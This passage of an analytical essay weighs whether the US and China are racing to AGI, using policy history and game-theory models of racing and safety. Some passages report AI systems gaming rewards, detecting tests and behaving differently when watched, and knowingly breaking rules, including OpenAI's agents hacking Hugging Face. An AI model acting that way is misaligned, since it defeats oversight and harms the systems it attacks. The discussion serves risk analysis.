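The United States is not a single actor either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which suggests that it has not consistently been racing. Whether the two countries are racing depends on whether a race means a government project to build AGI or companies trying to build it. Neither government is clearly running such a project, but both countries have such companies, and the American ones are far richer. People who claim that only one country is racing often judge one by its companies and the other by its government.

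### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, has warned for years about portraying AI development as a race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considered the dangers of that portrayal as well as those of an actual race, including neglect of safety and a higher risk of conflict. In a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this conclusion and largely accept it.

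In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke compare American claims with Chinese policy documents, party journals and the views of influential advisers, and look for signs of a huge state investment in AGI. They report that most of these advisers see current methods as a promising step but probably not enough for AGI, and that China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target. They say American companies are racing one another to AGI.

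This method can show who claims that China is racing to AGI and whether public evidence supports the claim, but not whether Xi has privately decided to race. The fact that the people making the claim are American is weak evidence against it, because a government racing in secret would not say so, and the warnings would come mainly from its rivals. The stronger evidence in the article is therefore about China's policies and spending.

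Some of the research supporting this view also comes from co-authors. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper on how technology companies have used the race story. Transformer's article, written by another of the paper's authors, draws heavily on it. ChinaTalk's debate is a more useful check because it included the opposing case and still ended with a similar view of Beijing's aims.

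### How the race entered American policy

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared for competition with China. The commission called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, according to Transformer. Some of its people later helped carry out such policies. *WIRED* traced the work on chip controls to several officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the commission.

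Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, describes another source of the policy in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. AI safety researchers had suggested restricting computing power to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. Triolo says this general concern came to focus on China during 2021 and 2022. In autumn 2022 Jake Sullivan, then US National Security Adviser, gave a speech linking advanced computing to national security, and the first sweeping chip controls came that October.

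In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, explicitly recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This went well beyond keeping chips from China, because it called for the US government itself to pursue AGI.

The Trump administration kept the language of a race but did not adopt that programme. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" on the cover, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), and Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* counts more than 90 federal actions in it. Yet the administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip it had banned from export in April, and many national security experts in Washington objected. A government that expected a sprint to AGI would probably have kept the ban, but the administration had a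 reason to lift it if it mainly wanted the world to depend on American technology.

Officials described the contest quite differently in 2026. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a June podcast episode, includes clips of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that China was "trailing substantially" and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that America could not lose the "AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, noted that the administration often uses the race to explain its drive for more energy and less regulation of AI companies. In September President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was ahead and would stay ahead.

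Later that month Trump received Xi in Washington. They agreed to use dialogue on AI and to work together against AI misuse, according to *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece in the state magazine Beijing Review. So the American government promised to win and to cooperate in the same month. The two aims are compatible if winning means selling more AI, but much harder to combine if it means gaining the power to dominate China.

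### The companies' part in the story

Technology companies helped spread the idea of a race, and many gained from it. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of public dollars to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to senators after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that limits on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

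Similar arguments followed about safety rules and defence spending. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI, and both won large defence contracts. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, calls the supposed arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government patronage.

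But the companies disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic has used competition with China to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both companies may talk about China out of commercial interest, but that doesn't settle which of them is right.

People who are paid to say that China is racing to AGI may still be right. A company that sells flood defences has a reason to warn of a flood whether or not one is coming, so its warning is weak evidence that one is. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that China is racing, and a lobbyist tells her that it is. The lobbyist would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so her estimate should rise only to about 21%. The lobbyist's pay gives her no reason to lower it below 20%, so she needs evidence from somewhere else.

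Other sources need the same scrutiny. Chinese officials would probably deny racing whether or not China was, and Beijing Review is state-owned. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which also funded some of the organisations that Transformer says shaped the Biden administration's thinking about the race.

Rendall and colleagues compare the AI lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information and a narrow interest in exaggerating foreign threats. AI companies fit this comparison only partly. They know more than almost anyone about how close their own systems are to AGI, so governments have good reason to consult them on that question, but they have no comparable knowledge of what the Chinese leadership intends.

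### If China's intentions change

The best reply from hawks is that intentions can change within months, so the United States should prepare for what China is capable of. Schneider, who thinks Beijing now sees AI as normal technology, says this view may be "three months away from being spectacularly wrong". He believes the Chinese government could change course if something frightened it enough. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) goes further, and already sees a barely controlled race between the two superpowers and another between companies. He says only money and physical limits hold back either race.

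ChinaTalk's staff considered how a change might happen. In one of their scenarios, a Chinese company builds a model far better at hacking than any before it, and the government takes the model for its own use, partly nationalises the company and lets it release only a weakened version. Three of the staff guessed that the chance of this was 15%, which is high enough to matter. The scenario also shows how China could begin a state programme without having planned one.

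The hawks' reply is a good reason not to rely on Xi's speeches. But it replaces the claim that China is racing with the claim that China could race, which needs evidence about capability. Chris McGuire, in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, says that total computing power is the key factor, and that large numbers of chips can make up for lower quality up to a point. If he is right, a decision by Beijing to race would not be enough. The government could pool China's existing chips fairly quickly, but making many more would take years. Anthropic cited an estimate that suggests Huawei produces only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia. If so, China would start far behind in hardware.

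China has still kept close to the frontier with less hardware. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Aqib Zakaria, a ChinaTalk writer, concluded that Chinese models were closer to the American frontier than people had thought, although Schneider noted that K3 was still worse than Mythos at hacking. A hawk could argue that a country this close might need only one more algorithmic advance or one successful theft. That argument is better than one based on China's total spending on AI, but it also strengthens the case for putting security before speed.

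The reply also holds only if the United States could not respond in time. Suppose China would need 18 months after deciding to race before it could overtake the best American systems, while the United States would need four months to notice the decision and another eight to respond. The United States could then wait for evidence of a race before responding. If China needed only six months, waiting would be too risky. Anyone who says that China's intentions can change within months should therefore estimate how quickly its capabilities could follow and how long the change would stay hidden.

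Some signs of a race to AGI would be hard to hide. ChinaTalk would look for a radical concentration of resources together with a change of tone from the government or major investors. If companies that had always released their models stopped, or their researchers disappeared from public conferences, that would also be a warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project partly because American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

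A takeover of a single company could be harder to spot, but Zakaria argues that the government would first have to learn, before release, that a model was exceptional. He doubts that Chinese regulators test for dangerous capabilities, so the company would have to tell officials, and they would have to believe it. Irene Zhang, who wrote the scenario, replies that the regulator is probably already in close contact with the labs. If she is right, Beijing could act quickly, and American analysts might learn of the takeover only when an expected model failed to appear.

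Judging countries by capability raises another problem for the hawks, because the United States is more capable than China. A Chinese planner who applied the same rule would have to prepare for an American attempt at dominance, whatever Washington promised.

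## When racing serves a state's own interest

If each government prepares for the worst the other could do, the two can end up in a race that neither wanted. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and it responds in kind. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis to argue that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. This is the case with frontier AI, because a model that finds weak points in American networks so that engineers can repair them will also find the same kinds of weak points in Chinese ones. The Chinese government can't tell from a satellite picture whether a new American data centre is for defence or attack.

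Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that, for this reason, racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whether it is one depends on what each government would do if it knew the other's choice.

### Three games

In the simplest model, two states each decide whether to race or refrain, without seeing what the other decides. Each state faces four possible outcomes: it races alone, neither races, both race, or it refrains alone. A state's beliefs about AI determine how it ranks these outcomes, and that ranking determines which game it is playing.

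| Game | Outcomes from best to worst | If the rival races | If the rival refrains | Beliefs that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race alone, neither, both, refrain alone | Race | Race | Coming first is worth more than the danger that racing adds |
| Stag hunt (trust game) | Neither, race alone, both, refrain alone | Race | Refrain | A race is bad even for the winner, but losing it is worse |
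| Chicken | Race alone, neither, refrain alone, both | Refrain | Race | One racer can manage the danger, but a contest between two would be worse than losing |

In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who expects the others to hunt hares should do the same. In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face.

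*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI models behave in such situations, pairs capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. But a capability race is a prisoner's dilemma only for governments that hold the beliefs in the first row. Given the same chips and the same rival, a government that thought even winning the race would probably end in disaster would be in a stag hunt.

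The three games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is useless, because a state does better by racing even when it trusts its rival to refrain. The payoffs have to change, for example through a penalty for racing. In a stag hunt, reassurance may be enough. In chicken, a government can gain by seeming reckless, since a rival that is convinced it will never back down does best to back down itself. If both governments try this, they both race and end up with the worst outcome.

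The expectation of a race can most easily cause one in a stag hunt. Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 5, racing alone at 3, a joint race at 1 and refraining alone at 0. Each does best to refrain if it thinks the chance that the other will race is below two-thirds. Both initially put that chance at 50%, so both refrain. Then a belligerent speech in Washington raises Beijing's estimate to 70%, and Beijing starts to race. American analysts notice, raise their estimate to 90%, and advise the president to race too. Each side now has good evidence that its fears were justified, although both still prefer mutual restraint.

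### The payoff tables

The payoffs in that example come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing by revising one payoff table three times. They start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assign. First they lower the value of both states racing, because that could cause catastrophes. Then they lower the value of racing alone, because reaching AGI first may not bring a decisive advantage. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint to reflect what cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, could add.

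| Version | Race alone | Neither races | Both race | Refrain alone | Refraining is better if *q*₀ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Joint race more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Coming first worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Cooperation worth more | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The last column is an addition to their tables. It assumes a 90% chance that the rival races if we do, and the paragraphs below explain how to calculate it.

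In the third version, racing still weakly dominates refraining, meaning that it never does worse and sometimes does better. If the rival refrains, racing and refraining are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and refraining 0. A state that saw any chance of the rival racing, and had no way to influence that choice, should therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in this version, which is true only of strict dominance.

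Their case in the third version therefore rests on a further claim, that a state which refrains makes its rival less likely to race. Let *q*₁ be the probability that the rival races if we race, and *q*₀ the probability that it races if we refrain. The expected values are then:

Racing: *q*₁ × (both race) + (1 − *q*₁) × (race alone)

Refraining: *q*₀ × (refrain alone) + (1 − *q*₀) × (neither races)

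If *q*₁ is 0.9, racing in the third version is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Refraining is worth 3 × (1 − *q*₀), which is more than 1.2 only if *q*₀ is below 0.6. For refraining to be the better choice, American restraint would have to cut the chance of a Chinese race from 90% to less than 60%, or to less than 27% with the payoffs of a supporter of racing.

In the first version, restraint is harder to justify when the rival is less likely to follow. If *q*₁ is only 0.5, racing is worth 3, as much as refraining would be worth even if it guaranteed that the rival refrained too. A state with those payoffs does best to race while its rival hesitates. This case is relevant because China doesn't clearly seem to be racing at present.

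Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect restraint to have an effect. Racing changes the rival's incentives, or at least what it believes them to be, and may persuade it that mutual restraint is impossible. A state that refrains can also still use agreements and threats to hold the rival back. Both reasons are plausible, but the tables limit how far the first applies. They are symmetrical, so a rival that believed it faced the first or second would gain by racing whatever we did, and *q*₀ would be almost as high as *q*₁. A rival that believed it faced the third would be indifferent if it were certain of our restraint and would race if it had any doubt. It has a positive reason to answer restraint with restraint only if it sees payoffs like those in the fourth. If it thinks it is playing chicken, our restraint gives it a reason to race. The effect of restraint therefore depends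 on which game the rival thinks it is in and whether it has a chance to respond to what we do.

Refraining from racing can also be the better choice when it has no influence on the rival. In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's decisive advantage, though they leave this out of their tables. Changing the value of a joint race in the third version from 1 to −1 makes it worse than losing. If the rival races with probability *q* whatever we do, racing is then worth 3(1 − *q*) − *q* and refraining is worth 3(1 − *q*), so refraining is better whenever *q* is above zero.

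People have long disagreed about whether losing is worse than extinction. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" meant that defeat was worse than annihilation. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk destroying the atmosphere with the first atomic test.

But even someone who agrees with Compton has to consider what happens if the rival races alone. Changing the value of a joint race to −1 leaves the value of refraining alone at 0, which assumes that the rival's AI could harm the United States only by obeying its makers. If China raced alone and lost control, the disaster would reach the United States as well. Suppose this possibility lowers the value of refraining alone to −2. A joint race at −1 is then less bad, so racing is again the better response to a racing rival. The choice depends on how much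 danger a state adds by joining a race already under way. It may add a lot, because a racer with nobody close behind it can slow down without being overtaken, or little, if the first racer is reckless anyway.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tell readers to focus on the order of the numbers, not their size, but any calculation of this kind depends on the size. If refraining alone in the third version is worth −10 instead of 0, as it might be to someone who fears a permanent foreign dictatorship, restraint has to bring *q*₀ below about 14% to be the better choice. The result in the fourth version depends just as much on valuing mutual restraint at 5. With that value and no influence over the rival, refraining is better as long as the chance that the rival races is below two-thirds. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5, the limit would be one-third. Choosing 5 partly assumes that cooperation will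 succeed, which a sceptic doubts.

### Where the models disagree

Abraham and colleagues, who work at the research organisation RAND, ask what the payoffs depend on. In their model the country that gets AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If one accelerates and the other keeps to a baseline pace, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, which is less than half. If both choose the same pace, the odds are even. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains

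(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a slower country has a 25% chance of winning. A country that accelerates alone then gains 20, minus the cost of accelerating. If that cost is 15, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 25, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which is a stag hunt with these payoffs. Despite the title of their report, they find that the race can be either game.

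In this model, mutual acceleration remains stable however large the cost *c* is. Once the rival accelerates, a country bears *c* in full whether or not it joins in, so it might as well improve its chance of coming first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might be greater if both countries accelerated, and that this would change the results. In the example, if the second country to accelerate added another 30 to the cost, it would do better to stay out. The model therefore assumes that joining adds no danger, but most of the argument depends on how much it adds.

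In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint can hold if a country that accelerates can expect its rival to accelerate permanently afterwards, *p* is high enough, and both countries earn more per round at the baseline pace than when both accelerate. The last condition may well be met, because two countries that both accelerate spend more and largely cancel out each other's gains. But if AGI is likely to arrive in the next round or two, there is little time left for punishment, and the countries are again tempted to accelerate. On this model, people who expect AGI very soon have more reason to expect a race, whatever they think about the danger.

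Katzke and Futerman arrive at a trust game more directly. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and refraining alone 0. A state with those payoffs should refrain unless it is at least 89% sure that its rival will race. They value racing alone so low because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its own democracy. They assume that states want above all to survive, and that superintelligence would defeat any army. Such a military advantage would make losing the race terrible, but also losing control of the AI, since nobody could defeat it either. They argue that it would also make loss of control more likely, because it would require a very rapid leap in capability, and control methods that worked before the leap might fail after it.

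Their paper also describes a case in which a state builds superintelligence anyway. The United States is about to succeed and thinks it has a 90% chance of keeping control. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It faces a 10% chance of the worst outcome if it goes ahead and a 20% chance if it stops, so it goes ahead. The result depends on treating the two outcomes as equally bad. If China had the same 90% chance of keeping control, and American leaders considered Chinese dominance a third as bad as losing control, stopping would be as bad as an 8% chance of losing control. That is less than the 10% chance from going ahead, so the United States should stop.

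Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already studied the problem in a 2016 paper, which Abraham and colleagues describe as foundational. In the 2016 model, competing teams choose how careful to be, and being careful slows them down. Their choice depends on how far apart they are, how much they would hate to lose to one another, and what they know about each other's progress.

In a simple version of the model, each team has a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. To each team, a safe win of its own is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the other team is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If the leader has safety *s* and is ahead in capability by Δ, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s*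 − Δ, which gives the follower an expected value of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower, so it stays behind as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. If the lead is 0.2 and the teams are complete enemies (*e* = 1), the leader can't raise its safety above 0.2 without being overtaken, which means at least an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the limit rises to 0.4. If the lead is also 0.5, the leader can be perfectly safe.

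In that model, a close race between enemies is the most dangerous kind. Enmity has a strong effect partly because the model assumes that disaster is never worse than losing to a complete enemy. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which they treat as completely safe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

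For two equally capable states that are complete enemies, the paper's formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each does best to pause even if the other races. When the states are less certain what building superintelligence would take, a sprint is less likely to decide the winner, so the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 in one of the paper's examples.

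Suppose the leader is ahead by slightly more than a rival could gain by racing. For costs between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, whatever the other does. This is the situation American hawks fear, a responsible leader facing a reckless rival. Yet the leader prefers to pause even then, because it still has about a 62% chance of winning and racing would add to the risk.

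That result depends heavily on the assumption that pausing is completely safe, and on a definition of pausing that lets a state keep developing AI more slowly. The paper is also an unreviewed preprint. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A third author, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the three papers do not independently confirm one another.

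Roussel and colleagues think losing control of AI is increasingly seen as dangerous, which would move states towards restraint. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. The letters and polls are decent evidence about researchers and the public, but a government gives up very little by founding an institute compared with pausing AI development. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. Leaders also have shorter time horizons than states, so a president who faces an election in two years may care more about a visible lead than about an accident that might happen under a successor.

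### Whether danger makes rivals careful

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Roussel and colleagues. Its model has a "suicide region", a range of values for AGI in which states race even though the expected loss from ruin makes the project a bad bet. A larger loss from ruin does not deter them, since the point at which they start racing stays the same and the region gets wider. According to a popular account of this reasoning published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction, because everyone shares it but only the winner gets the prize.

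A state that shares a risk with everyone else still bears its own part of it. If joining the race raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 20%, the state's own people are 10 percentage points more likely to die, and the deaths of foreigners would not make up for that. A state can rationally ignore the risk only if the risk would be just as high without that state in the race. That may be true for a minor participant, but it is hard to believe of the United States, whose companies are setting the pace.

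In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show how danger can restrain rivals who care only about themselves. They model two firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits.

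Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 4% a year at full speed, and safety advances at half that speed. Keeping to the safe pace lowers their profit growth by 2 percentage points, so both are better off pacing themselves once a race carries the equivalent of a constant disaster risk above 2% a year. But restraint isn't necessarily stable just because it would benefit both firms. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is stable and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer stable. A firm that pauses can then count on its rival not to run far ahead, because doing so would endanger the rival's own profits.

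Fudenberg and Koh's result differs from RAND's because in their model the danger depends on how far the leader has gone, and both firms can keep adjusting. A country that refrains while its rival races avoids none of the danger in the RAND model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it can remove the rival's reason to keep racing. That works only if the rival sees the danger too. If Beijing thinks the risk is 10% a year and Washington thinks it is negligible, Beijing's pause gives Washington no reason to stop.

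The models also differ on whether knowing about a rival's progress makes a race safer. Roussel and colleagues note that in the 2016 model, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Both can be right, because the effect depends on whether a competitor can respond to what it learns. A team that chooses only once, and learns that its rival is just ahead, knows how much safety it must give up to win. A firm that can respond later uses the same knowledge to check that its rival is keeping pace, and a long delay before it finds out lets the rival build up a lead. Governments can revise their AI policies, so the second case seems closer to theirs, unless takeoff is so fast that they have no time to respond.

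### Why hurry could cost control

Most of these models assume that racing makes a catastrophe more likely, usually through loss of control. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding the behaviour they want. But rewards only approximate what people care about, and Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Training also shows what a system does but not why, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently in use. Frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring.

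These problems would exist without a race. To explain what a race adds, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which each developer has a range of capability that it can handle safely. Safety research widens that range, and tests show how close the developer's best system is to the edge. But a test helps only if the developer can stop when the result is bad. A laboratory with excellent tests may find signs of deception and still go ahead because it expects a competitor to release a better model within days. So a race reduces the value of safety research already done, as well as the time for more.

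A race also diverts researchers and chips from safety work, and secrecy makes it harder for Americans and Chinese to share what they learn. Rendall and colleagues add that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for all. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is about 41%. Faster AI development also does little to speed up some protections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention legislation, public debate and agreements that would reassure the loser of a race.

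Several incidents in 2026 bear on the starting point of this argument. Rendall and colleagues cite reports by METR, OpenAI and the UK's AISI as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules meant to constrain them if that helps them earn a reward. Two of the reports cover an episode in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This evidence makes it hard to maintain that such behaviour is hypothetical or limited to careless amateurs. But breaking rules to achieve an assigned goal is different from seeking lasting power, and an incident that people can investigate afterwards is not yet a permanent loss of control. The incidents also don't show that competition with China caused them. Showing that would require comparing similar systems whose makers were under more and less pressure, and nobody has such a comparison.

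### Whether competition has to cost safety

One can reasonably argue that competition need not make AI less safe. A government that wants AI for its army wants AI that follows orders, since a drone swarm that ignores its commander is useless in a war. Companies want customers to trust their products. Competition therefore motivates a good deal of work on control. The argument is weakest for faults that don't show before deployment, because a buyer won't know to reject a system that obeys in trials and disobeys later.

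Carelessness can also slow a racer down. Abraham and colleagues suggest that acceleration might cause minor accidents, and that a public backlash could then stall the country that was racing. If that happened often enough, the safer developer would also be the faster one over several years. This effect is most plausible when accidents are frequent, visible and small, and it offers little protection against a rare disaster with no warning. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that their results could change if speed were unrelated to risk.

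Many precautions are also cheap, if Astral Codex Ten's estimate is right, so speed and safety conflict sharply only over measures that cause major delays, such as a long pause. People would want those measures if a cheap test found something alarming.

Supporters of faster development add that better AI can do safety research itself. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher at about human level and use it to align more powerful systems. It disbanded the team responsible in 2024, after reportedly failing to give the team the computing power it had promised. This one case doesn't refute the idea, but it illustrates the difficulty that a company in a close race has a strong reason to use automated researchers to make its next model more capable instead.

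The balance between these considerations depends on how close the race is and how burdensome the precautions are. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If these men believe they are in a stag hunt, they would be expected to say this, because each would slow down if the others did. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its competitors to slow down, and could say so without slowing down itself. Observers could tell the two cases apart only once a company was confident that its rivals had slowed and had to decide whether to do the same.

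## The view that takeoff beliefs should not drive policy

Any model of a race to AGI must assign a value to getting there first, which depends largely on how fast AI improves afterwards. Some critics think governments should not base AI policy on a guess about that speed. They give three reasons, sometimes in the same article: a fast takeoff is unlikely, nobody knows enough about takeoff to build policy on it, and governments should choose policies that do acceptably well whether or not a fast takeoff happens.

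Some of these reasons still depend on takeoff beliefs. A government that puts adoption first because it expects a slow takeoff is relying on a forecast as much as one that races. If we know as little about takeoff as some critics say, we can't confidently predict a slow one either. A policy that works whether takeoff is fast or slow makes the forecast unnecessary, but such a policy may not exist for every decision.

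### Why AI might change the world slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will transform society slowly. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to use those products, and the spread of their use through society. They accept that methods may improve suddenly, but they think the benefits and dangers come mainly from use, which has its own speed limits.

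One limit is safety. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is useless for an early warning. Failures like this make institutions careful. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

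Another limit is that AI often has to learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but it took more than two decades because every round put people at risk. People also change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

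Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far surpass people who have AI to help them. They predict that it won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. To their credit, they offer predictions that can be tested. But they discount persuasion experiments in which people give up small sums to charity, so an AI that raised more money than professional fundraisers would not refute their prediction about persuasion.

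In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks American security officials are preparing for a sprint against China to AGI that will be over in a few years, when they should be preparing for an "AI diffusion marathon". He bases this on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argues that leadership in technology has depended less on inventing technologies than on spreading them widely through an economy.

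In Horowitz and Kahn's example, a German engineer, Nicolaus Otto, built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but Ford, an American company, came to dominate the early car market through better production methods. They want Washington to train officials to use AI, modernise its data systems and spend billions of dollars buying AI, especially for the Pentagon. They cite industry surveys in which 88% of companies' AI pilot projects never reach regular use. China, meanwhile, aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027.

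The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group says Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, while the boldest will set the pace. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

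Those surveys count anyone who uses AI at all, so they are compatible with AI's small share of working hours. The forecasters' better argument is that a takeoff doesn't need hospitals or law firms to adopt AI. In their scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI laboratories, the government and the armed forces. Laboratories need little permission to use their own models and are better at using them than anyone else. Slow adoption outside the laboratories would do little to slow the loop in which AI improves AI, though it could delay the factories and weapons that would turn better AI into power.

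Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no such moment, but compares the process to Mount Everest, whose slope is continuous but steep. The two sides disagree about how fast the increase will be, and smooth progress so far doesn't settle that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. They argue that a state which adopts unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself, and so has little reason to be reckless. They compare AI in this respect to nuclear power, which caused no arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. That is a good reason not to expect a race to put untested AI into hospitals. But the security-competition frame is mostly about armed force, so someone who rejects it because they expect a slow takeoff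 also needs evidence about armies, such as Fearon's or Ding and Dafoe's.

### Whether anyone knows enough

In September 2023 Matt O'Shaughnessy, then a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* about policy built on claims that superintelligence was near. He said these claims rested on doubtful assumptions. More data and computing power were not guaranteed to keep producing better AI. Good training text might run out, and companies might not be able to sustain the rising costs. He also thought people still played a central role in most of the striking examples of AI seeming to act alone.

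Three years later his technical doubts look weaker. Companies have so far sustained the rising costs, and OpenAI's agents have broken the rules meant to constrain them, as in the attack on Hugging Face. He gave driverless cars as an example of huge investments that had yet to pay off, but Waymo was an established leader in that field by the time Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

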